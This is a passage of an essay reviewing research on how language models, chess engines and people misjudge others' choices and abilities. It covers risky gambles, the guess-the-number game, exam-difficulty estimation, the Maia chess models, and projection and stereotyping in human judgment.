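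The prompt also told the model that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages a calculation. It said the person would receive 10% of the result as a bonus, or nothing if the result was negative. This bonus rule can change which option is better. For example, a certain $5 has a higher expected value than an even chance of winning or losing $20. But the certain $5 pays a bonus of 50 cents, while the gamble pays $1 on average because the loss is not deducted. The comparison counts someone who takes the gamble as irrational, although she earns more on average. People may therefore have good reason for some of the choices that depart from expected value.

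Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what a monkey would choose. These predictions were less rational than those it made when the prompt described a man or woman of a given age. Their correlation with expected value was 0.87, compared with 0.96 or 0.97. But they were closer to what people had actually chosen, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the prompts describing a man or woman.

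This result suggests that GPT-4o could predict people's choices better than it did when asked about people. Some of the mistakes it predicted for monkeys must have been mistakes that people make, because random errors would normally have lowered the correlation with human choices. Nobody tested monkeys, so the result is not evidence about how monkeys gamble.

### Agreeing with people about other people

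For the inverse task, Liu and colleagues used an experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017). People saw 47 choices between bags of candy and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular candy. Someone who takes a bag with only a black candy over a bag with four other colours seems to like black a lot, but taking the only bag on offer reveals nothing about the chooser's preferences. The models compared the choices two at a time, and Liu and colleagues turned the 1,081 comparisons into a ranking.

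When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated 0.97 with people's. A formula that assumes the chooser follows the noisy-choice rule produced a ranking that correlated 0.95 with GPT-4o's and 0.98 with people's.

The correlation of 0.97 shows close agreement with people's inferences, but the experiment never compared either set of inferences with what the chooser really liked. Two observers who share the same wrong forward model will agree and both be wrong, just as two dog owners may agree that a dog looks guilty. If a shopper takes the black candy only because that bag is nearest, a person and a language model may both conclude that she loves black candy.

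The shared assumption may do little harm with candy, because it takes little thought to pick a bag you like. It is more likely to do harm with decisions like the gambles, where people depart from expected value in regular ways. People seem to make a similar mistake when they predict such decisions. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people underestimate how much risk sways others. However, Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the choices in their own data, so we don't know whether people would have predicted them more accurately than the models did.

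### Guess the number

In some games, a player has to judge how well other people reason. In the guess-the-number game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, often two-thirds. Suppose five people choose 60, 50, 33, 22 and 10. The average is 35 and two-thirds of that is about 23, so the person who chose 22 wins. The person who chose 10 may have reasoned further than anyone else, but lost by overestimating how far the others would reason.

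Economists describe this reasoning in levels. Level-0 players pick at random, so their picks average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects 33 and picks 22. A level-*k* player picks 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which approaches 0 as *k* grows. If everyone reasoned without limit and expected the same of the others, they would all pick 0, but people rarely do.

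In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on sixteen versions of this game that other researchers had already run with people. The prompt described the opponents, and each model played each version 50 times. Four models adjusted sensibly to their opponents, choosing much lower numbers against people at a game theory conference than against first-year students. The fifth, a small Llama model, usually chose numbers around 40 whoever it was playing.

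The table shows four of the versions, all with 18 players. The winning number is the fraction multiplied by the average of the numbers people chose in the original experiment.

| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Winning number | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Undergraduates, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
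| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| Game theory conference, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that these four models overestimated their opponents, because they chose lower numbers than people had. But a player has to choose below the average to win, so choosing a lower number doesn't by itself show overestimation. All four models chose numbers below the winning number against the game theorists, while three chose numbers above it against the economics students. HSE University says in its press release that the models often lost by playing too cleverly, but the study compared averages and didn't count wins.

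The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents, so a model could have been imitating a member of the group instead of trying to beat the group. If so, people's average is the right comparison, and all four models were below it in every row.

With only two players and a fraction below 1, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the safest choice against anyone. Yet GPT-4o averaged 24 against a student. No belief about the student could justify this, so the mistake comes from failing to analyse the game.

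The models also changed their guesses in response to some descriptions that should have made little difference. In the original experiments, angry people chose higher numbers than people in a neutral mood, but sad people didn't. Claude averaged 19 against neutral opponents, 47 against angry ones and 23 against sad ones. GPT-4o and Gemini also guessed higher for sad opponents, as if any strong emotion made people reason badly.

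Other studies have found models reasoning less deeply than people. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (Lu, 2025) analysed nine older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and put them between levels 0 and 1, below typical human players. But the models were playing against other models, so their guesses may not show what they would predict about people.

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared three standard models with three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Across three games, the standard models generally reasoned less deeply than people, while the reasoning models often reasoned more deeply. In the guess-the-number game, the reasoning models were on average at least one or two levels of reasoning above the standard ones.

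All six models could find a good number when Kader and Lee told them what the others had chosen. Without that information, they also had to predict the others' choices, and deeper reasoning doesn't guarantee a better prediction. Against the undergraduates in the second row of the table, a level-2 guess of 22 would have been close to the winning 24.5, but a level-4 guess of 10 would have been much too low.

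### Predicting averages and predicting grudges

More recent studies have mixed results. The most favourable, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), published in Nature, covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each version of the experimental material, then compared the simulated answers between versions to get predicted effects. These correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gives a correlation of 0.85. Predictions were also good for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so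 it wasn't just repeating results from that data.

However, the predicted effects were systematically too large, which a correlation doesn't reveal. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. The model would help a health department pick the best message but mislead it about whether that message was worth the cost. Claude's reaction to sad opponents may be a similar exaggeration, in which a model gives too much weight to a difference between people that could matter.

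These results don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues. A survey experiment measures how the average answer changes, and many opinion questions have no correct answer for a model to calculate. GPT-4's success also doesn't show that models have improved since 2024, because although the paper is new, GPT-4 is older than GPT-4o.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well language models predict individual decisions. Companies usually first train a model to continue text, which produces a *base* model, and then train it further to give answers that people approve of. The study compared 120 base models with their further-trained versions on predicting 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller.

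The base model predicted people better than the version with further training in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. People in these games remember how the other player has treated them, and may turn down a profitable offer from someone who has been greedy. Shapira and colleagues suggest that further training pushes models towards behaviour people endorse and away from how people actually behave.

The further-trained models were the better predictors about four times as often as the base models in one-off games, and about twice as often for choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, when players had nothing to retaliate for yet. So the training doesn't make models worse at predicting people in every situation. In simple situations, the sensible choice is a fairly good guide to what people do.

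### Models as stand-ins for people

A model could predict people's choices by working out what it would choose itself, much as surrogates do when they project. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they told GPT-4o to choose between the gambles itself, its choices correlated 0.93 with expected value, compared with 0.94 for its predictions of people. A model that calculated expected values in both tasks would produce the same figures, so the results don't prove projection. But they make a model's own choices relevant to how well it might predict ours.

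Those choices resemble people's in some ways. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between standard and premium versions of products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. The average model chose the premium version more than twice as often for a treat as for a replacement, and people also choose premium versions more often for treats.

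According to the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues tested, this happens because someone buying a treat cares more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes. A model might therefore correctly predict that a customer in a farm shop will buy the expensive jam, but wrongly predict what she will do if its price rises. The study compared the models with this theory and with earlier research on people, but did not put the same questions to new participants, so its conclusion partly depends on the theory being right.

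Models' attitudes to risk also differ from people's, and models aren't always closer to maximizing expected value. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini were more cautious than people in lottery games, though o1-mini was closer to people's choices. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 120 people a betting game. People bet more as the odds improved, but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their money whatever the odds.

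*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that all twelve models tested were risk-averse when choosing investments, but to different degrees. Changing the order of the options, or adding a third that was plainly worse than the others, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. A model that projected its own preferences onto people might therefore make different predictions about the same person depending on how the question presented the options.

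### Capability, wording and human data

More capable models still made the error in these tests. In the gamble experiment, the larger Llama 3 model predicted people better than the smaller one, but it also tended more to predict rational choices. GPT-4o had the strongest such tendency of the three and predicted people no better than the larger Llama. Shapira and colleagues report that the base models' advantage grew with size, and Sun and colleagues found that neither size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made models choose more like people. Nobody seems to have repeated Liu and colleagues' test on the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

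Capability may also improve some predictions while making others worse. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave models classic psychology questions to answer for themselves. On questions about preferences, such as attitudes to losses, more advanced models gave more human answers. Claude 3 Opus gave the same answer as most people on four of six questions, while the older Claude 2 did so on one. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, more advanced models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

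If a model used its own answers to predict people, it would become better at predicting their tastes and worse at predicting their mistaken beliefs. Missing those beliefs would still lead it to misread what people want. For example, someone who overestimates the risk of flying may take the train, even though she would prefer to fly if she knew the odds. A model that assumed she knew the odds would conclude that she prefers trains.

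Changing the prompt helps a little. Asking for percentages made GPT-4o's predictions less extreme, and asking about a monkey brought them closer to human choices, though that isn't a practical method. Shapira and colleagues compared ten wordings in two of their games, including one that asked directly what a human would do and others that told the model to play someone selfish or emotional. The base models still predicted people's choices better than the further-trained models in 959 of 1,003 comparisons, so no wording restored the accuracy lost in further training.

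Training on records of what people have chosen works better. Liu and colleagues note that in 2021 Peterson and colleagues used simple machine-learning models to capture the choices in choices13k, and that Binz and Schulz later got similar accuracy by fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further) on them. People's gambles are therefore fairly predictable, so randomness can't be the main reason GPT-4o did badly.

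Fine-tuning can also help with situations that the training data didn't include. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for studies outside its training data were 36% better aligned with people's responses. Binz, Schulz and colleagues similarly fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments.

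Human data corrects an AI's model of how people choose, but predicting choices accurately doesn't settle what people want. Suppose a fine-tuned model correctly predicts that a man will take $30 for certain over a 50% chance of $100. He may dislike risk so much that the $30 really is better for him, or he may have misjudged the gamble and would change his mind if someone explained it. The prediction is the same either way, but he would welcome advice to take the gamble only if he had misjudged it. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need data on what people choose after an explanation, or on whether they later regret their choices.

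### Where the error comes from

Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text is part of the cause. Writers and editors remove mistakes from books and articles before publication, so a model learns from people at their most careful. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on edited and unedited text. It also can't explain why base models predict people better in long games, because the further-trained models started from the same text.

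The evidence is stronger that step-by-step reasoning contributes. On the same gambles, the correlation between GPT-4o's answers and expected value rose from 0.28 to 0.94 when it reasoned first. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models answering without extended reasoning often responded only weakly to differences in expected value. A model that works out which gamble is better may then give that as its prediction of what a person will choose, much as people who know where the violin is have trouble ignoring that when predicting where Vicki will look. A model playing a weak student could make the same mistake by solving the problem first. But reasoning also raised GPT-4o's correlation with people, from 0.48 to 0.61, so telling models not to reason would be a poor remedy. Models need to reason about how the person will decide as well as which option is best.

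The models may also have learned the error from people. People usually explain what others do by giving sensible reasons for it, and a model trained on those explanations would learn to do the same. A result from the inverse task supports this. When Liu and colleagues replaced the candies with electric shocks, people's inferences matched the rational formulas less closely. GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.87 with people's but at most 0.74 with any of the formulas. If it had only been calculating what a rational chooser's behaviour implied, it should have stayed closer to the formulas.

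Human feedback could then strengthen this tendency. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who rate a model's answers may reward those that match how they expect others to behave, rather than how others actually behave. For example, if a model explains a stranger's careless choice as a considered one, a rater will probably find the explanation convincing because she would have given it herself.

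## Language models and chess engines imitating weaker performers

When a language model wrongly predicts which gamble someone will take, it may have misjudged what they want or how well they reason. People's goals are clearer in exams and chess, because nearly everyone taking an exam wants the right answers and nearly every chess player wants to win. This makes it easier to test whether a system that outperforms people can predict their mistakes.

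### How hard is this question for a student?

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed more than 20 language models exam questions with the correct answers and asked how difficult each question would be for students. The questions came from the American medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, an American college admissions test. Real students had already answered them, so the researchers knew how hard each one was.

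They scored the models by rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Suppose students' results order five questions from easiest to hardest as A, B, C, D, E, and a model orders them B, D, A, E, C. The rank correlation is 0.3.

The models averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical questions to 0.41 on SAT maths. GPT-4.1 did best overall with 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34. The least capable models did worst, and GPT-5 had the highest score on the medical questions, so the results don't show that capability is a handicap. But beyond a certain point, models that were better at exams weren't reliably better at judging them.

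The models, especially the stronger ones, agreed with each other more than they agreed with students. Much of their error was therefore systematic, so asking several models instead of one could remove only part of it. They also tended to overestimate the students, rating questions as too easy. Rank correlation doesn't detect this overestimation, because it depends only on how the questions are ordered by difficulty. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that difficulty was also underestimated by the ten models that *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) tested on 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam.

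### Is this the curse of knowledge?

Li and colleagues attribute this to the curse of knowledge, which also affects adults who know where the violin is. Many questions that students find hard are trivial for the models. Of the hardest third of the medical questions, 70% were answered correctly by at least 90% of the models.

A direct test would give the answer to some models and withhold it from others, but in this study every model saw the answer before rating the question. Another result counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that a model rates a question as easy because it finds the question easy itself. Such a model should rate the questions it gets wrong as harder. But when Li and colleagues compared a question that a model had got wrong with one it had got right, the model had rated the first as harder only 56% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. They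 interpret this as evidence that the models lack insight into their own limits. But the models were rating difficulty for students, so the result also suggests that they weren't simply projecting their own difficulties.

There is clearer evidence that models can't set aside their knowledge when they act as someone else. When Li and colleagues told the models to answer the questions as a weak student would, the models' scores usually changed by less than a percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT maths fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, while GPT-4.1's score on the medical questions rose. The instructions included little about what a weak student knows, so the models had to infer it.

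Newer models do the same. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) told six models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil aged 10 or 11, and warned them that the pupil might make mistakes. Real pupils got 69% of the answers right. The models got between 96% and 98.5%, and the more capable model from each company was slightly further from the pupils' results. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did.

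A simulated student who is far too able is also useless for measuring difficulty. The Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing, gives the chance of a right answer as:

P(right) = exp(ability − difficulty) / (1 + exp(ability − difficulty))

This has the same form as the noisy-choice rule. A student with ability 0 gets an easy question (difficulty −1) right 73% of the time and a hard one (difficulty 1) right 27% of the time, so a class of such students would quickly show which is harder. A student with ability 5 gets them right 99.8% and 98.2% of the time, so it would take a very large class to tell which is harder.

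### Ways to predict students better

The simplest way to improve the ratings is to average them. When Li and colleagues averaged each model's ratings from the ordinary prompt with those it gave while playing a weak, an average and a strong student, the mean correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's rose from 0.34 to 0.47. They think the averaging mostly cancelled noise, because no single role helped consistently. Averaging four answers to the same prompt would test this.

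Newer models may also be somewhat better. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rate 201 of the same medical questions once each. Its correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.36 for GPT-5 on the full set, but the improvement is uncertain because the margin of error with 201 questions is about 0.1 either way. Xiong and colleagues also found that open models usually did better when asked which of two questions was harder than when asked to rate one on a scale, perhaps because a comparison doesn't require estimating the students' ability.

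Language models can predict students' test results much better by simulating a class than by estimating the results directly. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 631 maths questions from a national American test. When models were asked what percentage of students would get each question right, their estimates were almost unrelated to the real percentages. Each model then answered as 300 students at four skill levels, using a description of what students at each level can do. Averaged over ten models, the simulated percentages correlated 0.72 to 0.74 with the real ones, depending on the school grade. The three best models together reached 0.75 to 0.82.

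Some models that were worse at maths simulated students better. Gemma 2 9B solved 72% of the questions itself and had correlations of 0.61 to 0.74, while Qwen2.5 32B solved 93% and had correlations of 0.51 to 0.62. But a small Llama model that solved 81% simulated students worse than both, so being weaker at maths isn't enough to make a model simulate students better.

The simulated classes were also poor at predicting which wrong answer students would choose. Their most popular wrong answer matched real students' on 31% to 47% of questions. A random guess would match about a third of the time, since a question with four options has three wrong ones, though Acquaye and colleagues call the result modestly above chance. A teacher could use these simulations to find the hard questions but would learn little about what her pupils misunderstand.

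More specific instructions can help capable models. Zhou and colleagues told models which of five skills a student had, such as whether she could borrow from a whole number when subtracting fractions. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning on, the rank correlation between simulated and real difficulty rose from 0.24 to 0.86, but two Qwen models didn't improve. The test had only 15 questions, and someone had to work out the relevant skills first. Balog and Bakken limited what the model could remember. It wrote down a few facts from the text, then answered from those notes alone, which brought its scores closer to the pupils'.

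*HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model should be asked to predict a weak student's answers rather than act as the student. Acting as the student requires the model to suppress its knowledge, but it can use that knowledge to predict where she will depart from the right solution. In the paper's example, someone walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The average speed is 12 metres a minute, because the slower leg takes longer. When the model played a pupil who had got this question wrong, it gave the right answer. The paper's system, using the same model, predicted from his earlier answers that he would average the two speeds and say 12.5.

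On three sets of questions, the system correctly predicted whether a student would be right or wrong 75%, 61% and 63% of the time, while role-playing was correct at most 53%, 52% and 48% of the time. But students in the first set got 83% of the questions right, so predicting success every time would have been more accurate than the system, just as predicting what most patients wanted would have been more accurate than relying on their relatives. In the other two sets, always predicting the more common result would have been correct 57% and 61% of the time, only slightly less often than the system. The system was much better at estimating each student's overall ability than at predicting which questions that student would miss.

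Another approach is to train on real students' work. *StudentSim* (2026) trains a separate simulator on each learner's records and tests it on records left out of its training. Chess offers far more data of this kind.

### Maia and the weakened engines

Chess programs have been better than any person since about 2005. To give ordinary players a chance, websites usually weaken a program by limiting how many moves ahead it can look. Such a program could win as often as a beginner but lose through quite different mistakes, which would make it a poor model of one.

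McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested this on games from Lichess, a free chess website where the average player rating was about 1,525. They trained nine versions of a program called Maia, one for each 100-point rating band from 1,100 to 1,900, each on 12 million games between people in that band. Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, a very strong program that learns by playing against itself, but Maia learns to predict the move a person made instead of the best move. They compared Maia with Leela at several stages of Leela's training and with Stockfish, then the champion program, looking between 1 and 15 moves ahead (counting each side's move separately).

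| Program | Best accuracy at predicting people's moves | Rating of the players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1 move ahead | 39.1% | 1,900 |
| Stockfish, 5 moves ahead | 35.4% | 1,900 |
| Stockfish, 15 moves ahead | 41.1% | 1,900 |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1,100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1,900 |
| Maia, trained on 1,100-rated players | 50.8% | 1,200 |
| Maia, trained on 1,900-rated players | 52.9% | 1,900 |

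Weakening Stockfish didn't make it play more like a weak person. The strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including fairly weak ones. This makes sense because even beginners often find the best move when it is obvious, such as recapturing a piece. A weakened engine misses some of those moves and makes mistakes that people wouldn't.

Each Maia, by contrast, was most accurate for players close to the level it had trained on. But training on human games mattered more than matching the players' level. Even the version trained on 1,900-rated players correctly predicted 46% of the moves of 1,100-rated players, which matched the best engine's highest accuracy. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did, though all the programs predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones.

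McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that letting Maia look ahead made it 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves. Looking ahead presumably led it to good moves that the players it was imitating would have overlooked. Step-by-step reasoning may mislead language models in the same way when they predict which gambles people will choose.

### Better predictions from the same kind of data

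Maia's successors have become better at predicting human moves. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced Maia's nine models with one that takes the players' ratings into account, trained on 169 million games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which reads the whole sequence of moves in a game. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presented Maia-3 and compared it with the earlier models on about 884,000 positions. The original Maia family predicted 51.6% of moves, Maia-2 52.0%, Allie 55.9% and Maia-3 57.1%.

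GPT-3.5, a general language model, scored 53.7%, higher than either of the first two Maias. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody specifically trained it to play chess, but its training data presumably included many records of human games. So a system can predict people well without being built to do so, if its training includes enough of what they did.

*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that perfect prediction is impossible because the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. But some of this apparent randomness depends on the players' clocks, which earlier models ignored. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that takes them into account. It beat Maia-3 at predicting moves by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 when players had almost no time left. The second comparison is a little unfair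 because Maia-3 hadn't trained on such positions, but scrambling the clock information removed most of the new model's advantage there.

Chessformer gives the best evidence that playing strength is compatible with understanding weaker players. Monroe and colleagues trained the same neural network design on people's games to produce Maia-3, and on games Leela had played against itself to produce a version of Leela that beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The design improved both the prediction of people's moves and playing strength, and what each network learned to do depended on whose games it was trained on. A system therefore doesn't have to be weak to predict weak players, but however strong it is, it needs data about them.

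### Playing with a weaker partner

A strong player with a weak partner has to choose moves that the partner can follow up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two kinds of team chess. In one, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. In the other, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move. The weak partner on both teams was the Maia model trained on games by 1,100-rated players.

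One of their programs considered what the weak players would probably do over the next two moves. In the coin-toss game, its team scored 66% against a team led by Leela, counting a draw as half a win, but the program scored only 14% when it played Leela alone. Another program, which looked ahead using only Maia's predictions, scored 60% as the partner who names the piece, but less than 1% alone. The programs' weakness didn't explain this success, since a team with Maia in both roles lost to Leela's team.

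Part of the programs' advantage came from helping their weak teammates, and part came from setting traps that the opposing team's weak player was likely to fall into. A good model of someone's mistakes is as useful for exploiting them as for helping them, and a program's goal determines which it does.

These partners were programs, not people. The program that scored 66% planned with an exact copy of its partner, and its median score fell to 53% when Hamade and colleagues replaced the partner with 23 models of individual players. Programs designed for Maia lost when their partner was a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength as Maia. A program had to be designed for the kind of mistakes its partner made, as well as for the partner's strength.

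### Mistakes are easier to see when the goal is known

All these experiments measure ability and mistakes, which is possible because the researchers know the goal in advance. They can identify wrong answers with an answer key and use Stockfish to find moves that throw away a win. No one has a comparable standard for checking judgments about what a patient or a hen wants.

Suppose a woman plays chess badly against her young nephew because she wants him to win. A program trained on their games could learn to predict her moves very well, and Stockfish would count the same moves as blunders, but neither result would show that she was losing on purpose. A program that tried to help her by correcting her moves would make her nephew less likely to win.

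Even in ordinary chess, players' goals can vary. McIlroy-Young and colleagues left out the fastest games because their players often care more about not running out of time than about finding good moves. A move that looks careless may be a sensible way to save three seconds. Researchers can recognise this case from the clock, but most things people care about don't leave such a convenient record.

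## What the cases share and where they differ

A strong chess program that predicts a beginner's moves tends to expect better moves than the beginner plays. Surgeons who thought newborns felt no pain made the opposite mistake and underestimated what their patients could feel. The table lists the main errors in the cases so far and the case with the best evidence for each.

| Error | Cause | Direction | Strongest case | What exposed or corrected it |
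|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | The observer uses its own preference as the estimate | Towards the observer's preference | Relatives predicting what seriously ill patients want | Detailed talks with the patient, in some studies |
| Curse of knowledge | The observer can't set aside what it knows | Too much knowledge | Language models acting as weak students | Descriptions or records of what students can do |
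| Over-attribution of rationality | The observer works out the best choice and expects the target to make it | Too much reasoning | Language models predicting gambles | Training on people's actual choices |
| Underestimation | The observer wants signs the target can't give, or relies on a belief about its group | Too little feeling or need | Surgery on newborns | Measurements of babies' stress responses, and a mother's campaign |
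| Failure to foresee adaptation | The observer imagines the loss but not the adjustment to it | Too little wellbeing | Healthy people imagining dialysis | Patients' reports of their mood during a week |
| Self-serving inference | The observer gains from the belief | Whichever way benefits the observer | Negotiators reading a lawsuit file | Learning their side only after reading the file |
| Observer-induced behaviour | The target reacts to the observer | Either way | The dog's guilty look | Experiments that separated the scolding from the misdeed |

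Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. The relatives' errors could come from projecting their own preferences onto the patient, but they could also come from concern for the patient's good. The negotiators weren't judging anyone's preferences. The dialysis study showed that healthy people forecast badly, but it didn't test a way to improve their forecasts.

The errors go in both directions. An observer that assumes the target is like itself tends to overestimate the target's knowledge or reasoning when its own is better, as language models did with students and gamblers. Observers who relied on a belief about a group, such as newborns or the poor, or who had something to gain, mostly underestimated the target.

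There are exceptions. Language models guessed too low against game theorists, apparently because they expected the theorists to reason further than they did. Cartwright overestimated how content slaves were, because slave owners benefited from believing it.

Healthy people imagining dialysis are another exception, because they use themselves as the model and still expect too little happiness. Van Boven and colleagues describe how people first estimate how they would feel in the other person's situation, then adjust for differences between themselves and that person. The healthy people probably went wrong in the first step, by misjudging how they themselves would feel after years on dialysis, and a correct adjustment in the second step wouldn't fix that.

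When people project their own preferences onto others, they can err in either direction. A daughter expects her father to make the same choice about a ventilator that she would, so she may overestimate or underestimate his desire for one. The errors lean one way only when the observers as a group want something different from the targets, as healthy and sick people may.

### Using oneself or using a category

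People usually know that others differ from them, but their estimates of others' views often stay too close to their own. Epley, Keysar and colleagues propose in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004) that people start from their own view and adjust it in steps, stopping at the first estimate that seems plausible. Suppose a woman rates her own wish for aggressive treatment at 9 out of 10 and thinks anything from 3 to 7 is plausible for her husband. Starting from 9, she stops at 7. If her own wish were 1, she would stop at 3, even though she knew the same things about him.

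In one experiment, 70 students read stories about a man and then heard ambiguous messages he had left on an answering machine. In one message he called a comedian hilarious. Depending on the version of the story, he had loved the show or hated it. Some students judged whether he meant to be sarcastic, on a scale from −1 to 1, and their average ratings differed by 1.13 points between versions where he had a good experience and versions where he had a bad one. The others predicted how the listener, who didn't know what had happened, would take the message. The listener would hear the same recording in both cases, so these predictions should have been the same, but they differed by 0.61 points. The students making them had removed a little under half of the effect of their own knowledge. In other experiments, time pressure made people's estimates more self-centred and rewards for accuracy made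 them less so.

Epley and colleagues thought that people might start from their own view less often when judging close friends, whose views they already know, or members of radically different groups, for whom their own view may seem irrelevant. But Wang, Simpson and Todd (2023) argue in *Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment underlies social inferences about known others* that people also start from their own view when judging people they know.

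For the other groups, the psychologist Daniel Ames proposed in 2004 that people project onto those who seem similar to them and apply stereotypes to those who seem different. His own studies supported this, but all four replications in *Strategies for the inference of mental states* (Ishii and Takezawa, 2017) contradicted it. Participants projected regardless of how similar the other person seemed.

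Later evidence supports a weaker version of the rule. *Disentangling the effects of similarity, familiarity, and liking on social inference strategies* (Sened, Phan and Thornton, 2024) reports on 1,136 people who judged the beliefs and preferences of celebrities, invented characters or their own acquaintances. People relied more on their own views when they felt similar to the target and more on stereotypes when they felt dissimilar. Those who knew the target well made more use of what they knew. But people who liked the target relied more on both their own views and stereotypes, so similarity isn't the only thing that matters.

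Reminding observers that other people are different may not help. In two studies by Ames, Mor and Toma, looking for differences made people stereotype less when they were thinking about the group, but more when they were thinking about themselves. A doctor who keeps reminding herself that her patients are unlike her could therefore rely more on stereotypes about them.

Judging people's preferences by their category can be worse than projecting one's own onto them, as *Demeaning* (Schroeder and Epley, 2020) illustrates. Schroeder and Epley asked 107 students and 101 homeless people in Berkeley, California, how important three needs were to themselves and to a typical member of the other group.

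| Average importance, from 1 to 10 | Homeless people's own rating | Students' prediction of it | Students' own rating | Homeless people's prediction of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying hunger | 7.29 | 8.76 | 7.65 | 6.87 |
| Feeling respected | 6.88 | 5.88 | 7.32 | 7.45 |
| Having meaning and purpose | 8.23 | 5.79 | 8.02 | 8.24 |

The students' predictions were off by 1.0 to 2.4 points, and the homeless people's by at most 0.8. Homeless people predicted almost the same ratings for meaning and hunger as they had given for themselves, which is what projection would produce. Predicting this way worked because the two groups gave similar answers. If the students had assumed that homeless people were like them, their average error on each need would have been less than half a point.

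A more dramatic result from the same study is weaker evidence. Students had to say whether a typical homeless person would rather attend a free meal programme or a wellness programme offering counselling and support groups. About 76% of students predicted the meals, while only 48% of homeless people chose them. But as with the professionals who picked breast cancer patients' top priorities, the 76% doesn't show how many homeless people each student thought would want the meals.

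The students could have made this mistake without disliking homeless people. Schroeder argues elsewhere that people can treat another mind as weaker than their own out of indifference, because they aren't actively trying to read it.

### Equals misread each other too

These cases can show how errors arise, but not how often stronger minds misread weaker ones. Researchers and historians write about hens' floors and newborn surgery because somebody got them wrong, so correct guesses, such as a farmer's that his hens like grain, go unrecorded. The choice of questions matters even within one study. The survey of doctors in Taiwan would have given a misleading picture of them if it had asked only about disclosure or only about treatment.

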